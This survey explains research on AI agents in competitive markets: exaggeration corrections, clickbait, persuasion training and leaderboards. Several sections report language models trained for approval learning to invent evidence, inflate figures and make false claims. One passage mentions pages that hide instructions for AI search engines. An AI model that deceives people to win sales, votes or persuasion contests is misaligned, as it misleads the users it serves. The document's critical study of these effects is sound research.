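The buyers in this experiment started afresh with every question, so they could not learn which tools had let them down. The store could help by publishing records of what each tool delivers. In Zheng and colleagues' model, the user's agent keeps its own records instead. For each platform, it stores a correction $\omega$ and subtracts this from the reported value to get the platform's score:

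$$S=A-\omega.$$

The correction starts at zero. Each time the user consumes an item from the platform, the agent compares the report with the true value and updates the correction:

$$\omega_{\text{new}}=\omega+\eta\,(A-r-\omega),\qquad 0<\eta\le 1.$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how much the latest experience counts. At $\eta=1$, the correction equals the most recent overstatement.

In the two-platform example, both platforms report 1. After one purchase from each at $\eta=1$, the agent's correction is 0.1 for the strong platform and 0.7 for the weak one. This brings their scores to the true values, 0.9 and 0.3, and users get 0.87 on average from then on. Both platforms still exaggerate, but the agent can subtract the exaggeration as long as it is steady. With $\eta=0.2$, the weak platform's score would still be 0.23 too high after five purchases.

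The correction may discourage a platform from becoming honest. If the weak platform starts reporting 0.3, the agent still subtracts the old correction of 0.7, and the score falls to −0.4. The agent would then choose it about once in 670 requests, versus about once in 21 if it kept exaggerating. The correction would not change until someone bought from the platform again.

A platform could also report honestly at first, so that the agent applies only a low correction, and then exaggerate. At a rate of $\eta=1$, a user's first purchase after the change fully corrects the record. A lower rate lets the platform profit from exaggerating for longer. But when items vary in value, a high rate lets a single unusual purchase determine how the agent treats the next report.

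*Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* (2023) takes a related approach to a feed in which providers choose how strongly their items attract clicks, while the value after the click is fixed. The feed's learning algorithm encourages providers to choose click rates that suit the platform, although they can still exploit the algorithm while its estimates of them are uncertain.

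### How many interactions the correction needs

Zheng and colleagues prove a guarantee that compares the whole market with each user's *original platform*, the one the user would otherwise have stayed with. Let $G$ be a lower limit on how much users would gain over their original platform if every score were accurate, with the agent still choosing by softmax. Let $\delta$ be the most by which a platform's overstatement, $A-r$, can vary over time for any one user. After $T$ interactions per user in a market with $n$ platforms, the average gain over the original platform is at least

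$$G-\frac{n\Psi}{T}-\frac{\delta}{2\nu},\qquad \Psi=\sum_{j\ge 0}\bigl(1-e^{-(1-\eta)^{j}/\nu}\bigr).$$

The term with $\Psi$ covers the harm to users while the agent learns about the platforms. An overrated platform harms a user only when the agent picks it, and that purchase corrects the platform's record. The total harm from each platform's initial exaggeration is therefore at most $\Psi$. At $\eta=1$, $\Psi$ is slightly less than 1, so this harm is at most the value of one wasted purchase per platform. The last term covers changes in exaggeration, which past purchases cannot fully reveal.

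Users are sure to do at least as well as on their original platform, on average, when

$$T\ \ge\ \frac{n\Psi}{G-\delta/(2\nu)}.$$

Suppose there are 10 platforms, with $\eta=1$, $\nu=0.2$, $\delta=0.02$ and a gain of $G=0.15$. Then $\Psi=1-e^{-5}=0.993$ and $\delta/(2\nu)=0.05$, so the guarantee requires $9.93/0.10\approx100$ interactions per user. With 20 platforms, it requires about 200. Each extra platform adds another record to learn, but a user still makes only one purchase at a time. Adding users does not help, because each agent learns only from its own user.

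A hundred interactions is plausible for someone choosing articles or videos but a lot for someone buying guitars. With a learning rate of 0.2 instead of 1, the number rises to about 1,030.

The guarantee also weakens quickly as exaggeration varies more. In the same example, raising $\delta$ from 0.02 to 0.05 increases the number of interactions from 100 to about 400, and at 0.06 or above the guarantee disappears. The condition restricts how much the items can vary, as well as how platforms behave. A platform that always reports 1 and sells items worth between 0.4 and 0.8 overstates by 0.2 to 0.6, so $\delta$ is 0.4 even though its reports never change.

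A lower temperature lets the agent make better use of accurate scores, but it also makes its choice more sensitive to errors in them. The last term of the guarantee therefore grows as $\nu$ falls.

### Worse off at first

Users get less value early on, while they are learning which platforms are good. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which the original platform is worth $c$, one new platform is worth 1, and all the others are worth nothing. Every platform reports 1, and $\eta=1$. Over the first $n/2$ interactions, users get an average of at most $2(1+c)/n$ per interaction. With 20 platforms and $c=0.5$, that limit is 0.15 over the first ten interactions, compared with 0.5 from staying with the original platform. One of the new platforms is twice as good as the original, but users at first spend most of their time on worthless ones.

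Part of the loss comes from how the agent chooses. It keeps trying new platforms even after it has found the one worth 1, because every untried platform still has a score of 1. An agent that returned to a proven platform would waste less. An agent could also start with a record of the original platform, which the user already knows.

A platform could also escape a bad record by reopening under a new name, which would reset its correction to zero. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulates this kind of seller, which controls several identities with separate reputations. Records also depend on users being able to judge what they received. For some services, such as car repairs, buyers often can't tell afterwards whether they needed what they paid for. In simulations of such markets, *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) found that reputation had mixed effects on AI sellers'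 honesty and no consistent effect on welfare.

### When even accurate scores do not help

Zheng and colleagues simulated markets with 128 users, 4,096 interactions per user and up to 32 platforms. The platforms learned by trial and error how much to exaggerate. In an artificial market with 16 platforms, users without the correction got 0.039 less value than from their original platforms, on the 0-to-1 scale. With the correction, they got 0.048 more, although about a third of users still lost out. When the platforms exaggerated fully throughout, users with the correction still got 0.030 more than from their original platforms.

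They then built a market from 2,048 musical instruments and related products sold on Amazon. They grouped similar products into 32 catalogues, treated each catalogue as a platform, and measured value by how closely a product's description matched a user's request. The correction again helped, but users still got slightly less value than on their original platforms, by 0.014 without the correction and 0.008 with it. The statistical uncertainty in the second figure allows for a tiny gain.

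Exaggeration explains little of the remaining loss. With 16 platforms, the best available product was worth 0.039 more than the original platform's recommendation, compared with 0.178 more in the artificial market. The randomness of the softmax rule made users 0.046 worse off, more than the 0.039 available, so they would have lost out even if no platform had exaggerated. Lowering the temperature from 0.1 to 0.03 turned the average loss into a gain of 0.006, although the uncertainty range still included zero.

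The Amazon result is weak evidence about shoppers because it measures value by how well a product matches a user's past purchases, which is a doubtful measure. In two small samples of real ratings, this match had correlations of 0.10 and −0.19 with the user's rating. When Zheng and colleagues instead measured value with a model trained on ratings, users with the correction got 0.009 more value than on their original platforms. The correction reduced the harm from exaggeration under both measures, but whether users gained from the larger market depended on the measure.

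The simulations also show that the guarantee can be very conservative. In a market designed to meet its conditions, users were ahead within 128 interactions, while the guarantee required 1,465. The artificial and Amazon markets did not meet the condition on $\delta$ in any useful way, because platforms there could switch between honesty and full exaggeration.

### Persuasive explanations in a market of language models

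In Zheng and colleagues' model, each report is a single number. In *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (Hong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), platforms instead write short explanations of why their product suits the user, and a language model assesses how credible each explanation is.

Hong and colleagues built 1,200 shopping requests in each of three Amazon categories: musical instruments, video games, and sports and outdoors. For each one, they took a real customer's last highly rated purchase as the *target* and had a language model write a plausible request that the target would satisfy, without naming it. The user's agent then sent the request to six platforms, and each returned one product with an explanation. The agent ranked three of the products, and a simulated buyer bought one of them or nothing.

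Two platforms wrote strict explanations that disclosed weaknesses, two wrote balanced ones, and two wrote selectively positive ones. The selectively positive explanations could play down drawbacks and sound more certain than the evidence allowed, but they could not invent facts about the product. The two platforms that wrote them supplied a third of the products but won 73–78% of the top positions.

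In a second version, each purchase led to a simulated review. A language model compared the review with the platform's explanation and recorded whether the explanation was reliable. The agent could consult up to ten of these records for each platform. The positive platforms' share of top positions fell to 36–41%, only slightly above their share of the products. Purchases of the target rose by 5.8 percentage points, to about 50%. The gain was 3.6 points in markets where the positive platforms competed only with balanced ones, and 2.3 points where they competed only with strict ones.

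The records measured whether explanations were reliable, not whether buyers were satisfied. In one case, a platform recommended a guitar speaker but warned that it was actually a bass speaker and might sound different. The buyer disliked the sound and returned the speaker, but the platform got a high reliability rating because its warning was correct. The positive platforms rarely got the lowest rating. About half of their records were "mixed", and a series of mixed records was enough to make the agent discount their claims.

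Other tests support the finding that persuasive wording matters. When every platform stocked every product, platforms with different styles often submitted the same one. If that product ranked first, the version with the positive explanation won 97.5% of the time. Hong and colleagues also tried four language models as agent, buyer and reviewer in the sports category. The positive platforms won 46% to 78% of top positions without records and 22% to 49% with them. Target purchases rose with all four models, but only by 1.3 to 2.3 points.

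Sharing records between users sped up learning. Over the first 50 requests, the positive platforms won 39% of top positions with shared records, 57% with separate records and 73% with no records. The gap between shared and separate records nearly closed after 100 requests, and sharing did not increase target purchases overall.

More platforms did not help users in this market either. As the number of platforms grew from 6 to 24, the target was more likely to be submitted, but purchases of it fell by 13 points even with records. The agent still showed only three products, and many more competed for those places.

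The experiment shows how language models respond to persuasive text, and is weaker evidence of how people do. In the main tests, one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote the explanations, ranked the products, chose what to buy and reviewed the purchases. The reviewer was instructed to mention any gap between the product and what the explanation had led the buyer to expect. Real reviews are often missing, vague or fake, so they would reveal exaggeration less reliably. The target is also only one product that a customer liked, and another may have suited them just as well.

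Each platform also kept the same style throughout. A real platform that noticed it was losing top positions could change its wording, perhaps by admitting a minor weakness to make its other claims more credible. The experiment therefore shows only that records can work against steady exaggeration, which is also the case Zheng and colleagues' guarantee covers.

### When clickbait and quality rise together

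Nothing in these models limits exaggeration, because users discover that an item is poor only after choosing it. On a feed, users can often tell quickly that they dislike an item, and leave. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, show that when users can do this, creators who use tricks to win attention may also need to offer better content.

In their main example, a creator chooses a level of quality $q$ and a level of gaming $g$, such as sensational language that gets a post shared. The platform shows each user the content with the highest engagement, $q+g$, among the items the user would accept. The user's benefit is

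$$u=q-\frac{g}{t}+\alpha,$$

where $t$ is the user's tolerance for gaming and $\alpha$ is the benefit from content that took no effort at all. A user who would get less than zero leaves. The creator pays $q+\gamma g$, with $\gamma<1$, so gaming is a cheaper way to raise engagement than quality is. Creators are paid 1 for each user they win, whatever the user gets from the content.

Suppose all users have $t=1$ and $\alpha=1$. Users will tolerate a gaming level of up to 1 in content with no quality, and each extra unit of gaming requires an extra unit of quality to keep them. Content with a quality of 0.5 will therefore have a gaming level of 1.5 and give its users a utility of exactly zero. Better content contains more clickbait because users tolerate more of it when quality is higher.

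With two such creators, the equilibrium can be worked out exactly:

| How the platform recommends | Average quality users get | Average user benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **By engagement, gaming is free ($\gamma=0$)** | 0.67 | 0 |
| **By engagement, gaming costs half as much as quality ($\gamma=0.5$)** | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| **At random** | 0 | 1 |
| **By quality** | 0.67 | 1.67 |

Ranking by engagement makes creators invest in quality, but they use it to support more gaming, which cancels the benefit to users. Users are better off with random recommendation, which gives creators no reason to invest in quality or gaming. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this holds whenever all users have the same tolerance and $\alpha$ is positive. Ranking by quality would be best for users, but a platform usually can't observe quality directly.

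The table also shows that making gaming harder unexpectedly lowers average quality, from 0.67 to 0.14, because creators have to put more resources into gaming to compete and have less left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could therefore raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, which would make gaming easier. But doing so could leave users worse off, since in this example they benefit slightly more when gaming is harder, even though quality is lower.

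The results are less clear when users differ in tolerance. In a similar model based on viewing time, with two levels of tolerance, ranking by engagement is better for users than random recommendation in some cases and worse in others. With many levels of tolerance, ranking by engagement can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality, because each creator targets a group too small to justify much investment.

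Immorlica and colleagues looked for the link between gaming and quality in survey data on tweets shown to 1,730 Twitter users. They measured gaming by readers' ratings of how angry an author seemed, and quality by the number of "favourites". The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the feed ranked by engagement and 0.09 in the chronological feed. It was close to zero for non-political tweets in the chronological feed. The data are consistent with the model, but favourites are themselves a form of engagement, so the results could look much the same if angry tweets attracted more favourites without being any better.

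## What happens to language models trained to win an audience?

In Tang and colleagues' tool market, AI sellers rewrote their descriptions, but the underlying models did not change. A developer can go further and train a model on the outputs an audience prefers. This changes how the model writes about every product or topic, and the businesses that use it may not know about the change.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports that when language models were trained to win an audience, small gains in sales, votes and engagement came with larger increases in deception and harmful rhetoric. The version presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives the same headline figures.

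### Three contests for a simulated audience

In the sales task, a model read an Amazon description of an electronic product and wrote a one-paragraph pitch. In the election task, it turned the biography of a candidate for the US Congress into a short speech. In the social media task, it wrote a post about a news article. The instructions for all three tasks required the model to stay true to the source. Each task had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

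El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 characters. The characters came from films, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*. Each character read two texts, wrote thoughts about them and chose one. The characters saw only the texts, so they couldn't check claims against the source.

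During training, both texts came from the same model. The first method, *rejection fine-tuning*, trains the model on the text that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it. The second, *text feedback*, also trains the model to predict what each character thought, in the hope that it will learn which parts of a text worked. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log \pi(m_y\mid a)-\sum_{i=1}^{20}\log \pi(t_i\mid a,m_1,m_2).$$

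Here $a$ is the source, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two texts, $m_y$ is the winner, and $t_i$ is what character $i$ wrote. $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to a text. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the first term.

Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on new sources. It won these shares of the comparisons, where 50% is a tie:

| Model and training | Sales | Elections | Social media |
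|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen, winning texts** | 50.1% | 52.4% | 55.4% |
| **Qwen, winning texts and thoughts** | 50.5% | 53.0% | 57.5% |
| **Llama, winning texts** | 56.3% | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| **Llama, winning texts and thoughts** | 55.9% | 54.9% | 52.4% |

The headline figure of 6.3% more sales therefore means a win rate of 56.3% instead of 50%. Every customer had to buy from one of the two sellers, so the contest could shift sales between them but not raise the total. Both pitches also described the same product, so customers would have received the same thing either way.

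### More wins and more misleading texts

GPT-4o, a larger model from the same family as the one that simulated the audience, judged each text by answering a yes-or-no question. It checked whether sales pitches encouraged or excused unfair or deceptive commercial practices, and whether speeches and posts contained numbers that the source did not, which El and Zou call disinformation. It also checked speeches for populist phrases and posts for encouragement of unsafe or illegal acts.

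| Share of texts flagged | Model | Untrained | Trained on winning texts | Trained on winning texts and thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Misleading sales pitches** | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| **Added numbers in speeches** | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
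| **Populist language in speeches** | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| **Added numbers in posts** | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |
| **Unsafe encouragement in posts** | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |

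Rates rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons. In one pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. In a post about a bombing, a trained model changed "at least 78" deaths to 80.

Two of the three headline results combine figures from different models or training methods. In the sales result, the 6.3-point gain comes from Llama trained only on winning texts, which produced 5.7% more misleading pitches. The 14.0% increase in misleading pitches comes from Llama trained on the audience's thoughts as well. In the election result, the 4.9-point gain comes from Llama, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation and the 12.5% rise in populism come from Qwen. Only the social media result, a 7.5-point gain with 188.6% more disinformation, comes from a single trained model.

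Winning and dishonesty did not always increase together. Qwen gained almost nothing in the sales task, yet its misleading pitches increased by about half. Llama's posts won more often after training, though they added fewer numbers of their own. El and Zou report a strong correlation between winning and misbehaviour in eight of ten cases, but each correlation is based on only three data points, the untrained model and its two trained versions.

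### Small counts and a variable judge

Most of these behaviours were rare, so a large percentage increase can reflect a small number of texts. The 188.6% increase means that Qwen added numbers to about 49 of 1,024 posts instead of 17. The 14.0% increase in misleading pitches means about 27 such pitches instead of 23.

Even that difference of three or four pitches is doubtful. GPT-4o judged the texts three times, and in two runs it flagged 26 of Llama's pitches both before and after training. The whole increase came from the other run, when it flagged 18 before and 28 after. The three runs repeated only the judging, so they do not show how much the results would vary if El and Zou trained the models again.

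A rough calculation that treats the 1,024 texts as independent samples leads to the same conclusion. Only the increase in Qwen's posts with added numbers is well beyond what chance would produce. The next clearest change is the decrease in Llama's posts with added numbers.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. This time, rates rose in 13 of 20 comparisons. Disinformation in posts rose by 77% for Qwen trained with the audience's thoughts, but fell for the other three trained models. The untrained models' rates also changed. Untrained Qwen added numbers to 1.66% of posts in the main experiment and 2.70% in the repeat, so a change of about one percentage point can appear without any training.

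Some findings hold up. Qwen trained with the audience's thoughts added numbers to 4.79% of posts in both experiments, well above the untrained model's rate in either. Misleading pitches and populist language increased in all eight comparisons across the two audiences. That consistency is better evidence than any single percentage, although the trained versions are compared against the same few baselines.

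The judge's questions were also narrow. A false claim without a number did not count as disinformation, while a correct figure that the model drew from elsewhere did. El and Zou labelled 100 texts by hand, half of them flagged by GPT-4o, and their labels matched its labels on 88. This check is weak evidence about rare behaviour, because ten unflagged pitches are too few to reveal a low rate of missed cases. Even a low rate would matter. GPT-4o flagged about 1% of untrained Qwen's pitches, so if it had missed 1% of the rest, the true rate would be about twice as high.

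### Does the effect require a rival?

El and Zou attribute the change to market competition, but their experiment does not isolate the effect of competition. During training, each draft was compared only with another draft by the same model. A company with no competitors could use the same procedure to choose between two versions of an advertisement. El and Zou compare the trained models with untrained ones and with each other, but every trained model learned from the audience's choices between two drafts. They did not train a model on ratings of single texts, on randomly chosen drafts or on what would serve the audience best. Without such controls, the results show what happened when they trained models for approval, but not what competition added.

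Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026; a different Wei from the one who studied model licensing), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, come closer to testing what happens without a rival. They used 1,221 criminal cases from London's Old Bailey court, each with a fixed list of evidence. One model played the prosecutor and had three rounds to persuade another model, the juror, to convict. During training, the prosecutor's reward was the change in the juror's belief that the defendant was guilty, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

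Two models played prosecutors facing a sceptical juror, who began with a 10% belief in guilt. Before training, Qwen3-4B raised the juror's belief by an average of 0.49 and Qwen3-8B by 0.37. After training, both raised it by 0.86. The models went from inventing about one piece of evidence per case to more than six. They also invented more when they later played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they hadn't been trained for. No second prosecutor was competing for the juror's approval, so a model can learn to fabricate without a rival.

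Some of the fabrications may have been mistakes. When Wei, Desai and colleagues asked models whether fabricated claims were true, models with more training were worse at recognising the fabrications. But models taught to spot them almost perfectly still used about as many misleading and coercive tactics. Telling models which tactics to avoid helped at first, but the benefit faded as training continued, even though their written reasoning still listed the forbidden tactics.

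Changing the reward worked better. Wei, Desai and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from it for each type of misleading or coercive tactic that a judge model found. This cut the number of such tactics by more than half, while the models still became about a quarter more persuasive. The best results came from first training the models on honest examples written by GPT-5.4-mini. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B both played the juror and judged the tactics, so a person might have found the arguments less convincing or noticed other tricks.

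Training models to bargain gives similar results. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to negotiate as a buyer or a seller, rewarding it for its own share of the gains from trade. Each negotiation had one buyer and one seller, so neither faced a competitor. Buyers' honesty fell by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 4, and sellers' by up to 0.72. One trained seller got buyers to pay, on average, more than the item was worth to them.

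Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a single model to play both roles. Although a deal could benefit both sides in every negotiation, the trained model reached fewer deals when it played against itself, and total gains fell by up to 14% of what was available. Training both sides together did not produce cooperation, because each side was still rewarded only for its own share.

A third experiment did include a rival. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had two AI bidders compete for a client's business in 50 scenarios. After each session, a bidder could reflect and rewrite its own instructions. The bidders tended to become more deceptive, even without encouragement. When the rules allowed deception, one model, Qwen3-Max-Preview, raised its win rate from 12% to 56% with one revision while making more false claims. But every version of the experiment had two bidders,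 so it cannot show what the rival contributed either. Even before any revision, the bidders made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single-round sessions, although nobody had told them they could.

Together, these experiments suggest that rewarding a model for influencing someone, regardless of whether that person benefits, is enough to produce these results. Competition may matter earlier, because a company that is losing customers has more reason to train its model for approval and less reason to pay for safeguards. El and Zou's experiment begins after the company has made those choices.

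### Training against a search ranker

An audience can also be a ranking algorithm. In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to rewrite web documents so that they rank higher in search results. In each contest, five agents start with the same relevant document and rewrite it over 30 rounds. After each round, they see only the search engine's ranking of the documents, and they get no reward for accuracy.

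Mordo and colleagues trained models on pairs of documents, one ranked first and one ranked last. They used *direct preference optimisation*, which makes a model more likely to write the higher-ranked document and less likely to write the other. They built the pairs in two ways. In the static method, one model writes several versions of a document without rivals, and the ranker orders them. In the dynamic method, five copies of the model compete over many rounds, so the pairs also reflect how rivals respond.

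This comparison tests whether training data from a contest with rivals makes a difference, which El and Zou's experiment does not test. The table gives the share of rounds in which a trained version of the Mistral model ranked first. An agent with no advantage would win 20% of rounds.

| Training data and prompt | Against other untrained models | Against copies of untrained Mistral |
|---|---|---|
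| **Static, two documents shown** | 29% | 29% |
| **Static, full ranking shown** | 29% | 58% |
| **Dynamic, two documents shown** | 36% | 71% |
| **Dynamic, full ranking shown** | 60% | 75% |

Data from contests produced stronger competitors in every case. Mordo and colleagues conclude that an agent has to learn about its opponents as well as the ranker. But some of the advantage may come from having more data, because the static method, as they describe it, gives one training pair per query, while the dynamic method gives one per round, or up to 30 times as many.

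The other three models also benefited from dynamic training, though less than Mistral. Against a mix of untrained models, Gemma won 34% of rounds and Qwen 33%. Llama won 24%, no more than its best opponent.

Training also helped agents win with rankers they had not seen, but how much depended on the ranker used in training. The Mistral agent that won 60% of rounds with the ranker it was trained on won only 27% to 29% with three others. In one of those three tests, its lead over the best untrained agent could have been due to chance. An agent trained on a different ranker, Contriever, won 44% to 58% with three rankers it had not seen. A publisher may therefore do well without access to the search engine's ranking function.

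Training did not make the documents less faithful to their originals. Mordo and colleagues measured the share of sentences that the original document supported. For Mistral agents that saw the full ranking, this share stayed above one half for the first four rounds and was higher for the trained agent than for the untrained one in most rounds. Even with a share above one half, many sentences could lack support. An unsupported sentence may still be true, so the measure shows departure from the source rather than falsehood.

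Much of the contrast with *Moloch's Bargain* is probably due to the rankers, which compare a document's meaning or wording with a query. An invented detail helps only if it brings the document closer to the query. A simulated shopper, by contrast, may choose a watch case because the pitch says it is silicone, whether or not that is true. Each agent also started with a document that people had judged highly relevant, so it had less to gain from adding false information.

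The trained agent's documents were more relevant than its rivals' in the first round, but the lead had shrunk by round 30 as the untrained agents moved towards similar, highly relevant documents. When several trained agents competed, their documents became more alike. Training that gives one publisher an advantage may therefore make content more uniform once its competitors adopt the same method.

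### Rewriting pages without harming the answer

A publisher can also try to gain attention without making the search engine's answers worse. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoGEO, a system designed to do this by rewriting pages so that they feature more prominently in AI-written answers.

AutoGEO first works out what an engine prefers. For each query, it compares the page that features most in the answer with the one that features least, and a language model explains the difference. Other prompts combine thousands of these explanations into a short list of rules, such as covering all the key aspects of a topic. One version of AutoGEO gives these rules to a large model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asks it to rewrite the page. A cheaper version trains Qwen3-1.7B to do the same job, using the reward

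$$R=\tilde R_{\text{out}}+\tilde R_{\text{rule}}+\tilde R_{\text{sem}}.$$

The first term measures how much of the answer draws on the page and how prominently. The second is the share of rules that the page follows. The third rewards a rewrite for keeping the original's key points and not contradicting them. The tildes mean that Wu and colleagues put the three terms on a common scale. El and Zou instructed their models to be faithful but had no term like the third to reward it.

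Wu and colleagues tested AutoGEO on research questions with three engines. Each answer drew on five pages, one of which AutoGEO rewrote. Visibility is roughly the page's share of the answer, and precision is one of two measures of how faithful the answer is to its sources.

| Engine | Measure | Original page | Large rewriter | Small trained rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | Visibility | 20.2% | 43.8% | 38.5% |
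| | Precision | 96.1% | 97.0% | 96.9% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | Visibility | 19.5% | 35.5% | 33.3% |
| | Precision | 91.5% | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| **Claude 3 Haiku** | Visibility | 20.2% | 30.5% | 30.2% |
| | Precision | 96.5% | 85.0% | 84.9% |

With the Gemini and GPT engines, the rewritten page became much more visible. The answers were at least as faithful and, according to automated ratings, slightly clearer and more insightful. With the Claude engine, however, precision fell by more than 11 points. Wu and colleagues still conclude that AutoGEO preserves answer quality.

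On the Gemini engine, two manipulative methods that hide instructions to the engine in the page raised visibility to about 31%, less than either version of AutoGEO, and made the answers a little less complete, clear and insightful. So with this engine, the most effective way to gain visibility was also better for readers.

It is less clear that the third reward term, which rewards fidelity, kept the answers good. When Wu and colleagues removed it, visibility fell slightly, from 38.5% to 37.8%, so rewarding fidelity did not make the publisher less visible. But they report only visibility for this test, so we don't know whether the rewritten pages became less faithful. The large rewriter had no such reward, and its answers were just as good. The rules themselves may explain this, since covering a topic fully both helps readers and raises a page's visibility.

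"Cooperatively" in the title means that the publisher cooperates with the search engine, not that publishers cooperate with one another or that anyone chooses all the pages together for readers' benefit. If one of five pages increases its share of an answer from 20% to 44%, the average share of the other four falls from about 20% to 14%. If all five publishers used AutoGEO, these gains would largely cancel out, but readers could still benefit if every page became more complete. Readers could also be worse off if pages written to the same rules left out the details that had set them apart.

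## Do public leaderboards turn model development into this game?

Wu and colleagues' publishers rewrote their pages to suit a search engine. On public leaderboards, developers of language models compete for people's votes instead.

### How votes become a ranking

The best-known leaderboard of this kind started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LM Arena and now goes by the name Arena. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operator can't simply rank models by their share of wins, because some face stronger opponents than others. It therefore uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, a standard statistical method for paired comparisons. This gives each model $j$ a quality $R_j$ and assumes that model $j$ beats model $k$ with probability

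$$\Pr(j \text{ beats } k)=\frac{e^{R_j}}{e^{R_j}+e^{R_k}}.$$

This is the softmax rule with two providers and a temperature of 1. The operator estimates the unknown qualities by choosing the values that make the actual votes most likely. At those values, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair of models meets equally often, the models rank in order of total wins, as Hays, Li and colleagues show in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026).

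Arena publishes the results on chess's Elo scale. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote, and a 10-point lead means winning about 51.4% of votes. According to Hays and colleagues, the top model in early 2026 beat the 20th in only 58% of votes. That is a lead of 56 points, or an average of about three points per place.

With so many models this close together, a developer can lose several places when rivals release slightly better ones. A vote also counts the same whether the winning answer was slightly or far better, so a developer that wants votes is in much the same position as a provider paid for exposure. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) describes the standard design, in which the choice of models to compare doesn't depend on who is voting and a single score has to represent everyone's taste.

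### A contest over several skills

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model this as a contest between $N$ developers. Developer $i$ decides how much to invest in each of several skills, such as coding or mathematics. Its investments $x_i$ produce a list of skill levels $\theta_i=F_i(x_i)$, where the *production function* $F_i$ describes what the developer is good at building. Its payoff is its average win rate minus the cost of its total investment:

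$$u_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\sum_k w_k\,\sigma(\theta_{i,k}-\theta_{j,k})-c\Bigl(\sum_k x_{i,k}\Bigr)$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of skill $k$ in the evaluation, and $\sigma$ turns a lead in a skill into a probability of winning, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

In their example of specialisation, two developers compete on two equally weighted skills, which could be coding and writing. Investing $x$ in its stronger skill takes a developer to a level of $\log(1+x)$, and investing the same amount in its weaker skill takes it to only a quarter of that level. Each unit of investment costs 1/18. In equilibrium, the developer that is better at coding invests one unit in coding and nothing in writing, while the other does the reverse. Each wins two thirds of the comparisons in its stronger skill and a third in the other. Investing slightly more in the stronger skill would raise a developer's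 overall win rate by 1/18 per unit, which equals the cost. In the weaker skill the gain would be only 1/36 per unit, so neither developer invests there.

This comparative advantage has to be fairly large. If the weaker skill were more than half as productive as the stronger one, each developer would gain by working on both.

Now suppose both developers are equally good at both skills. In equilibrium, each invests 1.25 units in each skill, and their models are identical. The quality of the best coding model rises from 0.69 to 0.81, because a small improvement wins more votes when the rival model is close in quality. In this example, then, more variety means somewhat lower quality. In both cases, each developer wins half of its comparisons, just as it would if neither had invested, so all the gains from their spending go to users.

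Raman and colleagues prove more generally that developers with similar production functions end up with similar models, as long as small changes in the game don't shift the equilibrium much. Developers with very different production functions can also end up with similar models. In another of their examples, two such developers invest in entirely different things, yet the relative strengths of their models are almost identical. One skill carries 65% of the weight, and each developer puts all its money into whatever improves that skill most.

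### What has happened on Arena

Raman and colleagues then looked at Arena's ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations, from March 2024 to September 2026. They compared each developer's top model in eight categories, after removing differences in overall strength and in the difficulty of the categories. This left each developer's pattern of relative strengths and weaknesses.

These patterns were about as similar as they would have been if the researchers had shuffled the developers at random within each category. Some groups did resemble each other. Google's and Meta's models, for example, were both relatively good at creative writing and relatively weak at coding and mathematics. Some strengths and weaknesses also lasted. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer did better than its overall strength would predict in every quarter, or worse in every quarter. The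 patterns became more pronounced at first and then less so.

Developers also improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. If a developer trailed the best rival by 10 points more in one category than in another, its next top model typically improved by 4.8 points more in the first category. This estimate is based on 106 releases by 12 developers and allows for lasting differences between developers and categories.

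Some of this could happen without any reaction to rivals. A model that got an unluckily low rating in one category will probably be followed by one with a higher rating. Raman and colleagues corrected for this noise, and the estimate barely changed. But a model can also be truly weak at mathematics by accident, and its successor would then probably be better at it even if the developer had never looked at a leaderboard. Raman and colleagues' breakdown fits this explanation, because developers caught up mainly where they themselves were weak and less where a rival was unusually strong.

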